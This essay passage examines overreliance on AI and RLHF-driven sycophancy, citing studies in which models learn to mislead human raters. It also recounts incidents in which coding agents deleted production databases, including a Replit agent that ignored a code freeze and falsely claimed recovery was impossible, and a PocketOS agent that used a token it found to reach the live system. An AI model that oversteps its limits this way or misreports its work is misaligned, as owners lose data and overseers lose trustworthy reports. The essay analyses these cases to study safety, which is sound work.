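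These suits focus more on what the company led the public to expect than on what one person did. If OpenAI encouraged people to trust ChatGPT, it is harder to blame them for doing so. The company can point to terms that told users not to rely on ChatGPT's output alone, and a court would then have to decide which message an ordinary user was more likely to have seen. The eight states also note that OpenAI gave its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, whereas in Raine the company reportedly cited terms that barred anyone under 18.

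## Human raters misled during training

Clicks from ordinary users helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Developers also pay people to compare a model's answers before release, and these raters can believe a wrong answer as easily as the father did. Their mistakes go into the training data and affect the model's later answers to everyone, rather than causing one child to get the wrong dose.

### How human judgments become a reward

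A language model first learns to predict text, and at that stage it tends to continue a passage instead of answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an introduction to the method, gives the example of a large Llama model given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model named George W. Bush, then carried on with the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. After further training, a model would answer in one sentence and stop.

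That further training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows, in four steps:

1. The model writes two or more answers to the same question.
2. A person chooses the answer they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict such choices. It gives each answer a score, and a bigger lead in score means that people are more likely to prefer that answer.
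4. Developers train the original model to write answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

Whether an answer is true affects its score only if the raters can tell. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers a dosing question correctly but plainly 80% of the time, and the other 20% of the time gives a wrong dose with a polished explanation. Raters who have no time to look anything up see the two answers side by side and choose the wrong one in 60% of comparisons. The standard formula turns this into a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41 points, for the wrong answer. In an idealised version of step 4, training then changes the odds of the wrong answer as follows:

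new odds = old odds × (0.6 / 0.4)^β

Here β is how hard the developer trains for a high score. The old odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The model gives the wrong dose 27% of the time when β is 1 and about 65% of the time when β is 5. If the raters had chosen the wrong answer in 40% of comparisons instead of 60%, the same training at β = 5 would have cut wrong doses to about 3%.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the general rule. Under light training, a flaw becomes more common if answers with the flaw score higher on average than answers without it. Under heavy training, a few flawed answers with very high scores can make the flaw more common, even if sound answers score higher on average. The effect is small if the original model almost never makes the mistake. In the example, a wrong answer that began at one in 1,000 would still make up less than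 1% of answers at β = 5.

### What raters prefer

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early study of whether real raters lean this way. The study took 15,000 pairs of answers that the AI company Anthropic had collected with raters' choices, used GPT-4 to label each pair for 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and estimated how much each feature affected the choice. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose. But raters also favoured truthful answers, and no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about six percentage points.

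Sharma and colleagues also used 266 misconceptions to compare answers that agreed with the user's mistake against answers that corrected it and explained why. The reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeable answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also chose less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The mistaken beliefs were not the workers' own, so the agreeable answers could not have flattered them and had probably convinced them instead.

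*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a later study by researchers at Meta, finds a weaker and less consistent bias across three collections of human choices. In Anthropic's collection, people chose the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. In the rest, the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was 8.6 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose raters came from five countries.

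Some of that preference is harmless, because people should prefer agreement when the user is right. But when users were wrong about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena voters still favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, whereas Community Alignment raters favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The questions and models also differed, so the raters may not explain the whole contrast. Still, the contrast suggests that developers can reduce the bias by changing whom they ask and how.

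### Testing raters before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test directly whether training on raters' choices produces a model that is better at convincing people but no better at the task.

In the reading task, a small Llama 2 model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. The researchers trained one version with a reward model built from people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. In the programming task, a small coding model wrote programs, which counted as correct only if they passed every test for the problem. Problems had 34 tests on average. The model's training reward depended on only the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot had typically checked programs with two or three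 simple tests of their own.

Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, rated answers in the reading task. They had three minutes per answer and earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one. Ten engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it.

| Training reward | Rise in raters' approval | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
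|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three. If users responded as the raters did, the estimate of expected harm would rise by 50% to 62% while the error rate barely changed. The raters were still trying, since those judging programs spent slightly longer on them after RLHF. The reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong choices. The coding model wrote programs that were hard to read. One passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full set, while the model's clearer program from before RLHF had passed 58%.

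Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reviewed this experiment's code and reported, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, or word pieces, but the training code cut them to fewer than 500. The model therefore usually lacked the information it needed to answer, and the reward model received none of the passage. Under these conditions, the model could gain much more reward by sounding convincing than by reading carefully.

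When the critics fixed the version based on Chatbot Arena votes and switched to a model that could process longer texts, accuracy rose along with the reward. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues replied that many training systems cut long texts short, and that a rater with only a few minutes can't check a long article either.

The critics are probably right that the figures in the table are weak evidence of how far ordinary RLHF misleads people, because a careful developer would not hide the passage from both the model and its judge. The reply has some force when the judge lacks the facts, as when a rater must settle a dosing question without a reference book. The repaired experiment offers no reassurance there, because the repair consisted largely of supplying the missing facts.

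### Sycophancy before the raters arrive

Raters can't be the only source of sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic before its reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three tests of sycophancy on each of three small open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. After supervised fine-tuning, every model already had at least 92% of the score it would have after training on preferences. The preference stage raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

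*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces two kinds of sycophancy to different stages of training. Even a model that has only learned to predict text shifts towards B when a question includes "I think the answer is B", and shifts further when the claim comes from a professor. Giving up a correct answer because the user objects is largely absent at that stage but appears in every model with further training.

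The two studies conflict on this second behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that untrained models abandoned correct answers more often than finished models did. This may be because their simulated users challenged the models with arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues only asked "Are you sure?" Untrained models are also hard to test in conversation because they have not learned to hold one.

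The result from Yang and colleagues makes it less likely that raters are to blame, but doesn't rule it out. Larger models that had already been through preference training wrote a sizeable part of the example answers used in fine-tuning, so the small models may have picked up raters' preferences from those answers. Nobody outside the companies can check this without the larger models' training records.

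### The same mistake before and after release

A rater who picks the wrong dose because the explanation sounds good makes the same mistake as the father. A company may call this mistake a user's error after release, but during training it helps cause the model's behaviour. Anyone who wants to exclude human misreading from AI safety therefore has to make an exception for people whose judgments train the model.

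That exception is hard to limit to paid raters. Had the father clicked thumbs-up on the friendly wrong answer, his click could have helped train the next version, as users' clicks did in the GPT-4o update. He would have been both a careless user and a misled rater. If Yang and colleagues are right, such judgments matter less than most researchers have assumed, and the developer's choice of example answers matters more. But that choice is also part of training, so their finding would be no reason to leave the problem to users.

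### Time, pay and checkable answers

Time pressure partly explains the raters' errors in these experiments. People without a time limit had set the correct answers for the reading task, so the questions were not beyond human ability. But much real feedback is even more rushed. Wen and colleagues point out that it often comes from anonymous, untrained users who spend perhaps a minute on a comparison. Giving raters more time would also add a lot of work, since 100,000 comparisons take 5,000 hours at three minutes each and 50,000 hours at half an hour each.

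Paid raters may also differ from users, who have more at stake. The reading task tied pay to accuracy, and most raters still made more errors after RLHF. Hiring more raters helps only if each of them is right more often than not. With five independent raters, the majority is wrong about 32% of the time if each rater is wrong 40% of the time, and about 68% of the time if each is wrong 60% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) adds that raters who work under the same conditions may share the same bias, in which case checking whether they agree will not remove it.

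The age of the models is a fairer complaint. The 2023 study tested GPT-4, Claude 2 and other models of that time, and the 2024 experiment used models that were small even then. The 2026 studies of training stages used small models too, since most developers do not release a copy from each stage. Newer models' errors may be rarer but harder to spot, so these studies can't show whether newer models would mislead raters more often or less often.

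There is less evidence about the people than about the models. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) complained in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not evaluate how humans perceive it. That criticism is too broad, given the experiments by Cheng and colleagues on people who received flattering replies, but it applies to the 2026 studies of training stages, which measured only the models' responses.

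Developers can also avoid human judgment where a computer can check the answer, for example by running a program's tests. This works well if the check is complete. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness, accuracy improved and the models' wrong answers misled raters far less often. An incomplete check brings the problem back, as happened in their programming task, where the check was the two easiest tests. Shapira and colleagues would call that a failure to specify the reward properly, which puts the fault with whoever wrote the check.

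Rewarding a model for checkable answers doesn't prevent sycophancy on other subjects. In OLMo 3, one of the models that Yang and colleagues studied, agreement with users' opinions rose most, by 11.7 points, during training on checkable answers, which came after the preference stage. Yang and colleagues don't establish why. Many questions that people bring to a chatbot, such as whether to leave a job, also have no answer that a computer could check.

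### Helping people judge what they cannot check

Researchers who study scalable oversight look for ways to help people supervise a model on tasks they can't judge reliably alone. A developer might split the dosing question into parts, so the rater checks the child's weight, the strength of the medicine and the multiplication separately. Another model might point out possible errors in an answer, or write test cases for a program. In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had seldom tried such methods on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with.

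Some developers use AI judges alongside human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recently built one that first checks whether the user's claim is correct and then considers how the answer treats it. It matched the verdicts of five experts on 92.9% of 99 test cases. Human raters might also do better if they considered the two questions in that order, though the study did not test this.

The same researchers found that an AI judge can introduce its own bias. They wrote scoring instructions around 20 values, including empathy and supportiveness, that they expected to favour sycophantic answers. A small model trained under instructions that stressed these values agreed with users inappropriately 2.95 points more often than one trained under instructions that played them down. Randomly chosen values pushed the model in either direction, so a developer would have to test each set of instructions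 before relying on the judge.

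## Coding agents and approvals given without reading

The raters in these experiments had three to ten minutes for each answer, and their mistakes did no immediate harm. A programmer supervising a coding agent may spend only seconds on a command, and the computer runs it as soon as she approves it.

A coding agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read and edit files, run commands and contact other services. Suppose a programmer asks one to remove some old test data. The model writes a command that deletes a folder, and the software around the model shows her the command and asks for permission to run it. If she approves, the software runs it and passes the result back to the model, which proposes the next command. If she refuses, the model has to try something else. Many products also let her turn off these permission requests.

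The father had to measure out the medicine, which gave him a moment to look at the bottle, but the programmer's click is the last step before the harm. She relies too much on the agent when she approves a harmful command without reading it, or lets the agent run commands she should have checked.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was building an app on Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. He had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the software. According to SaaStr, the business community he founded, his instructions included eleven warnings in capital letters. SFist (2025) reports that he had also told the agent to show all proposed changes before making them.

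After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then reported that it had destroyed every version and that recovery was impossible. That was false, and Lemkin restored the data himself. He told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's report. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its database queries came back empty, but this is poor evidence of what caused the deletion, since its report about recovery was wrong.

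Nobody approved this deletion, even carelessly. Lemkin relied on the agent to obey a written instruction that the product did not enforce, whereas a permission prompt blocks the command until the user answers. SaaStr says a true code freeze was impossible to enforce on Replit. It partly accepts blame for not realising that the test version and the live app shared one database, but Replit had designed the product that way.

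Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and offered a refund. The company separated test databases from live ones and restricted the agent to the test database by default. It also improved the restore function and gave the agent access to Replit's documentation, which explains how to recover data. Masad promised a mode for planning without changing code, although SaaStr doubted that this would enforce a freeze. These repairs changed the system around the model and did not depend on users writing clearer instructions.

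### A user who knew the tool

Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course platform DataTalks.Club, had much more control over what went wrong. In early 2026 he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move another website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes servers, networks and databases. Terraform's "plan" command lists the proposed changes and its "apply" command makes them, so a person can read the list before any changes are made.

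Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against putting the new site on the same infrastructure as the course platform, but Grigorev thought two separate set-ups weren't worth the cost and trouble. Because of a configuration mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which resources were safe to delete. According to Fortune (2026), it erased the live system instead of just cleaning up duplicates. It also deleted the database, though Grigorev eventually got the data back, as he recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

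Grigorev wrote that he had let Claude Code run both commands "instead of going through the plan manually". A reader in the forum thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (2026) objected that the two steps exist so someone can check the plan before applying it. The objection is fair, especially since Grigorev teaches Terraform, though his expertise couldn't help him with a plan he didn't read. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* also describes a chain of small decisions that each sounded reasonable.

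### How often people catch a dangerous command

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless.

A better test inserts a command known to be dangerous. Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. 143 testers (13.6%) refused and about 86% accepted, well above the 65% acceptance rate that Skitka recorded for wrong directives.

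Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic calls this approval fatigue, and it resembles how drivers stop paying attention when their cars usually steer themselves well. The rate may also have fallen because the testers who reached 50 prompts were the ones who clicked fastest.

Anthropic published the experiment to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also had no database of their own to lose. Programmers working on real projects probably do better, but this experiment can't show by how much.

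Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

Experienced users of coding agents auto-approve actions more often than new users, but they also interrupt more. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with about 750. New users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every step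 to watching and intervening when needed. The Decoder was more sceptical, noting that intervention rises only slightly.

The reasons for interrupting give Anthropic's interpretation some support. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, which suggests that the user was following the work. Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But users can't interrupt a deletion that finishes before they can react, and the study doesn't show how many dangerous actions people stopped in time.

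### What happens to code review

Companies usually have a second check. A programmer submits a change as a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it before it joins the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied what happened to this check at a software company that told its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year.

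Among the 802 developers in the data, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Developers chose when and how much to use AI, so the tools may not account for the whole increase. The researchers' more cautious estimate is that AI use raised a developer's output by a factor of 1.46.

The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

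| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Because the total roughly tripled, the number of pull requests with a commented human review rose by about two thirds even though their share fell. The number merged without any human review rose about ninefold.

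The reviewers' workload seems to be a better explanation than blind trust in AI. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. And when He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as others to get a human review, and drew about 9% more comments.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. He and colleagues caution that this measure misses undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may also have read every line and found nothing wrong.

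Evidence from open-source projects is mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that AI-written pull requests typically had a review rate 8.1 percentage points lower than others. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

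### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy lowers a different part of the expected harm.

| Remedy | Where it belongs | What it mainly lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, better-placed prompts | System | Acceptance rate |
| Automatic screening of commands | System, using a second model | Acceptance rate |
| Actions that people can undo | System, including outside services | Average loss |
| Separate test and live environments | System, and the user who manages access | Average loss |
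| Stopping to ask when unsure | Model | Share of wrong outputs |
| Reading plans and limiting access | User | Acceptance rate and average loss |

Better placement of prompts looks promising because Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of individual permission requests. A plan explains the work before it starts, when changing direction takes little effort. The 39% figure suggests that people read plans, but many rejections probably concern design preferences, so it doesn't show that people would catch a dangerous plan.

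A product could also ask for approval only before irreversible actions. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 200 actions a day would ask once or twice a day. However, Claude classified the actions in the sample, and a product that asked so rarely would have to recognise irreversible actions reliably.

Anthropic prefers to address unread approvals with automatic screening. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In this mode, a second model, the classifier, checks riskier commands before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that a persuasive explanation can't affect its decision.

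The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers, and its performance did not decline over a session. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what Anthropic's staff wanted, it caught 83%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user's request to "clean up the PR" does not clearly authorise the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

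Users might also pay less attention once they know a classifier is running. Anthropic's data from real use are somewhat reassuring. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did.

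An incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, shows why separate environments and undo functions need to work together. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 encountered a login problem in the company's test environment. According to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume without asking anyone. The volume held the live database, and the disruption lasted 30 hours.

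PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the agent got around it with an access token, a kind of stored password, that it found on disk. The token worked on the live system at the hosting company, Railway. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent the same request deleted the volume at once. Railway recovered the data. It also extended the 48-hour period to requests from programs (Railway, 2026).

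Undo functions don't reverse everything, though. According to Replit's documentation, a rollback leaves the database unchanged by default, and users must restore the live database separately. No undo function can recall an email or a leaked password. Separation therefore seems the better first defence for live data, with undo as a backup, provided the agent can't reach credentials for the live system.

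Training can help the model recognise when it should ask. Claude Code stopped for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, but Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments, and the agent at PocketOS did not stop when it should have.

### "The user approved it"

If a company's agent deletes a database, the user's approval of the command can be a good defense, but it should shift responsibility to her only if she could understand the request and had time to judge it.

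To understand a request, a user must know what it will do, and the text of a command may not reveal that. If the PocketOS agent had asked permission to delete a volume and shown only its identification number, the user could not have told from the prompt that the volume held live data. The backups were on the same volume, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, so a prompt that didn't mention them would have left out the most important consequence of the deletion.

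Reading time also depends on the number of requests. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes 30 seconds to read properly, the user needs 100 minutes a day to read them all. Few people will do that with a product they bought to save time. In the device standards' terms, approving the two-hundredth request without reading it is closer to a use error than to abnormal use, and the maker should address it through design. The same reasoning applies to an employer that doubles its reviewers' workload and then blames one of them for missing a defect.

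Grigorev meets both conditions. He knew Terraform well, the plan was available to read, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that he had to apply it immediately. He bears much of the responsibility for not reading the plan. Lemkin and PocketOS never approved the deletions, so the argument does not apply to them.

The argument is stronger for people who switch the prompts off. The Claude Code setting that does this has "dangerously" in its name, so a professional who uses it can hardly claim she wasn't warned. She may also have good reasons to use it. On a disposable project with no access to anything valuable, constant prompts waste time, and a company that didn't let her turn them off would be patronizing her. She has chosen the risk if she knows what the agent can reach and only her own work is at stake.

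When a user approves an agent's actions without reading them, she accepts fewer of the risks if she doesn't know what the agent can access. Jer Crane of PocketOS said the company would never have stored the token if it had known the token could delete live data. A user also can't accept a risk on behalf of others, such as the car rental businesses that depended on PocketOS.

The maker's responsibility also depends on what else it offered. When the alternatives were constant prompts or a sandbox (an isolated environment that takes work to configure), the maker could predict that many people would turn the prompts off, and had a duty to look for something better. A user who can leave automatic screening on but disables it for work on a live system has a much weaker complaint against the maker.

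## Proposals for where AI safety research should stop

A company can owe its users a better approval prompt even if designing one isn't AI safety research. It could leave the work to interface designers, as carmakers do with dashboards. But a discipline's boundaries influence what its researchers read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?*. These boundaries can also influence what a company tests. In April 2025, OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the checks used to decide whether to release the GPT-4o update.

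### Any harm from AI systems

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose a very broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. The size of the harm and the research method make no difference.

They defend this by comparing three imaginary research communities. One ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Another automatically favours work on catastrophes from future systems, and a third accepts only engineering methods. The second and third communities may pass over a project that would prevent more harm because of its topic or method.

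An unrestricted research community will do at least as well as a restricted one if it ranks projects correctly. A funder who picks the best ten projects out of 100 can't do worse than one who picks ten from only 40 of them. But ranking is hard, because comparing a reminder about medicine labels with research on AI systems that might escape human control requires probabilities that nobody has measured. People who specialise in 40 projects may choose better among those than a general committee does among all 100.

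The definition seems to cover the father who gave his child a doubled dose. It does not require the AI system to be the only cause of harm, so the father's own part in causing it does not rule the case out. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also include overreliance on models among the harms they think the field should address.

The word "aims" limits the definition. A campaign to make parents read medicine labels would count if its organisers wanted to protect families from chatbot errors, but not if they were worried about people measuring doses with kitchen spoons, even if the leaflets were identical. This is odd but fairly harmless, since a project can belong to more than one field. The definition also leaves out some important work on AI, such as research on whether a government's use of AI is legitimate, or on justice for people AI has already harmed.

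### Only severe harm from advanced systems

Many researchers draw a narrower boundary. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, the field of AI safety "focuses on long-term risks" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-like abilities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give other examples, including a paper by Dalrymple and colleagues that describes the AI safety problem as a threat to human survival or to humanity's control over its future. Google DeepMind similarly leaves ordinary mistakes out of its safety strategy, although its strategy paper calls the subject AGI safety.

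The best argument for this boundary is division of labour. Human-factors engineers, regulators and courts already deal with wrong doses, and after most accidents there are people left to investigate and correct what went wrong, which would not be true after human extinction. If the field took on every harm from AI, it might shift money and attention towards familiar problems that are easier to study.

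Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on catastrophes would lose only its automatic priority, and would keep its priority wherever it had the most merit. But they suspect it won't prove to have more merit than other work. Someone who fears dilution will be more alarmed by that suspicion than reassured by the reply.

A bigger difficulty is that severity does not clearly separate the subjects. In the Delphi survey described earlier, reported in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), AI risk experts estimated the chance of severe or catastrophic harm by 2030 if companies and governments add no new safeguards. They put it at 35% for overreliance, 39% for AI misalignment and 52% for false or misleading information. Different experts rated different risks, and people concerned about extinction could object that "severe" is too low a bar. Even so, a field limited to severe risks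 would need another reason to include misalignment and exclude false information.

The research methods overlap too. Most technical work on AI safety uses existing models, even when it is meant to address future dangers. If two teams ran the same experiment on people who believe wrong answers, only the team that mentioned future systems would be doing AI safety under the narrow definition. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call this gatekeeping. It would be particularly awkward for research on human raters, who can believe wrong answers while training the next model.

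### Safety in deployment

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to the assumption that safety is a property of the model. They argue that this assumption lies behind companies' heavy spending on testing models for weaknesses before release, and behind policymakers' search for an amount of training computation above which a model becomes risky. Whether an output is safe depends on its context, which a model often can't see. They compare a model that nobody can misuse to a computer that nobody can use for bad things.

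The argument fits medicine well, because testing a sentence alone cannot establish how much harm it will do. "Give 10 millilitres" may be right for one strength of syrup and dangerous for another. A pharmacist who reads a wrong dose will probably notice the error, while a tired parent may not.

But Narayanan and Kapoor are especially concerned with adversaries, who can hide the context from the model. The father wasn't hiding anything, and if the chatbot had asked how strong the medicine was, he would have checked the bottle and might have seen the right dose printed there. Developers can therefore do more within the model about honest mistakes than about malicious use.

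Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies more generally that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that choosing between them takes care. This is hard to dispute, and it is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that repairs to the model alone are unlikely to succeed. The two positions differ mainly in emphasis, and neither excludes overreliance from AI safety research, since safety researchers can study deployed products as well as models.

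### The whole system, including people

Raji and Dobbe would start with a larger unit of analysis. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), they matched each of three technical problems from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with a real case and looked for difficulties the original framework had missed.

Dobbe sets out the theory behind this approach in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), drawing on the engineer Nancy Leveson. In her tradition, safety is an emergent property, meaning it belongs to the whole arrangement of technology, people and organisations, not to any one part. Suppose the chatbot gives the correct dose for the syrup the pharmacy has always sold, but last week the pharmacy switched to one twice as strong. The father measures what the chatbot recommends, and the child gets a double dose. An engineer who tested the model against its dosing table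 would find nothing wrong, because the fault lies in the pharmacy's failure to update the chatbot.

Several of the earlier cases have this form. In the PocketOS case, a researcher who studied only the agent's decision would have missed the overly powerful token and the hosting service's instant deletions.

The drawback of this approach is that a system has no obvious boundary. The system around the father includes the pharmacy, the company that printed the label and perhaps an employer who gave him a night shift. Somebody has to decide which of these to study, and the idea of an emergent property doesn't provide a way to choose.

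Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to defining AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude theoretical work, such as research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. This is a good objection to the definition but not to the methods of safety engineering, and work on overreliance requires only the methods. Dobbe has continued to argue for these methods, most recently in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a response to the International AI Safety Report.

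### Three layers of evaluation

Weidinger and colleagues also treat people and machines as parts of one system, but they turn the idea into a plan for testing. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) proposes three layers:

- Capability evaluation tests the technical parts alone, for example how often a model gives false answers.
- Human interaction evaluation examines what happens when particular people use the system for a particular purpose.
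- Systemic impact evaluation looks for effects on institutions, society, the economy and the environment, some of which appear only when many people use the system.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), which summarises the framework, describes capability results as early indicators of harm but not sufficient evidence of it. The trial by Bean and colleagues illustrates why, since the models' high scores when working alone did not predict how poorly people would do with them.

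For the fever medicine, a capability test would estimate the share of doses that are wrong, and an interaction test would estimate the acceptance rate. At the systemic layer, researchers might check whether parents had stopped ringing pharmacists and whether more children were arriving in hospital with overdoses. Together, these results would provide most of the information needed to estimate expected harm.

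Each layer is slower and more expensive to complete than the one before. A developer can run a set of exam questions overnight, but a trial with a thousand people takes months, and hospital figures arrive only after release. A company could endorse all three layers and complete only the cheapest. The framework doesn't define where AI safety research ends, but it does identify the work a capability researcher would leave undone if nobody else took up the other two layers.

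### Four tests for the doubled dose

A definition of the field isn't enough to classify a particular failure. Four simpler tests appear in the law, engineering and risk research behind the earlier cases, but they give different results for the doubled dose.

| Test | Result for the doubled dose |
|---|---|
| Did the user intend harm? | No, so this is not malicious use |
| Who could foresee the harm? | The company much more clearly than the father |
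| Where would a repair work? | In the model, the product or the father's habits |
| Who could prevent the harm most cheaply? | The father on one evening, but the company across many users |

Considering intent rules out remedies aimed at attackers, such as vetting users, but it doesn't help to choose between the company and the father, because neither wanted the overdose. Intent is also outside the technology, since someone who hoped to hurt the child could have asked the same question and received the same number.

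Foreseeability does distinguish the company from the father. If the company has measured that its chatbot gets one dose in 50 wrong, and can count how often parents ask about medicine, it knows roughly how many wrong doses it will supply. The father may know that chatbots make mistakes, but he can't tell that this answer is one of them. The test is less helpful if the company never measured its error rate, because applying it then requires judging what the company should have known.

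The developer could fix the dosing error by training the model to ask about the medicine's strength, the pharmacy chain could fix it by having its product look up doses in a table, and the father could fix it by reading the label. This test is better for planning repairs than for assigning the failure to a field, because its answer changes as the technology does. A dosing error that developers could not train away in one model may be easy to remove from the next. The best repair may also be made somewhere other than where the fault arose, as when a table in the product corrects a number that the model got wrong.

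The fourth test comes from Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, who argued in 1970 that the cost of accidents should generally fall on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. Suppose, using invented numbers, that parents ask a million dosing questions a year, that reading a label takes ten seconds, and that maintaining a reliable dosing table takes the company 500 hours a year. One family can read a label in far less time than the company spends on the table, but reading a label for every question would take nearly 2,800 hours, so the table needs less than a fifth of the work. The two would take equal time at 180,000 questions a year.

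A small pharmacy with 20,000 questions a year would fall below that point, so Calabresi's test would place responsibility on the parents. But the calculation assumes that every parent checks. If many don't, the pharmacy may still be the only party that can reliably prevent the harm.

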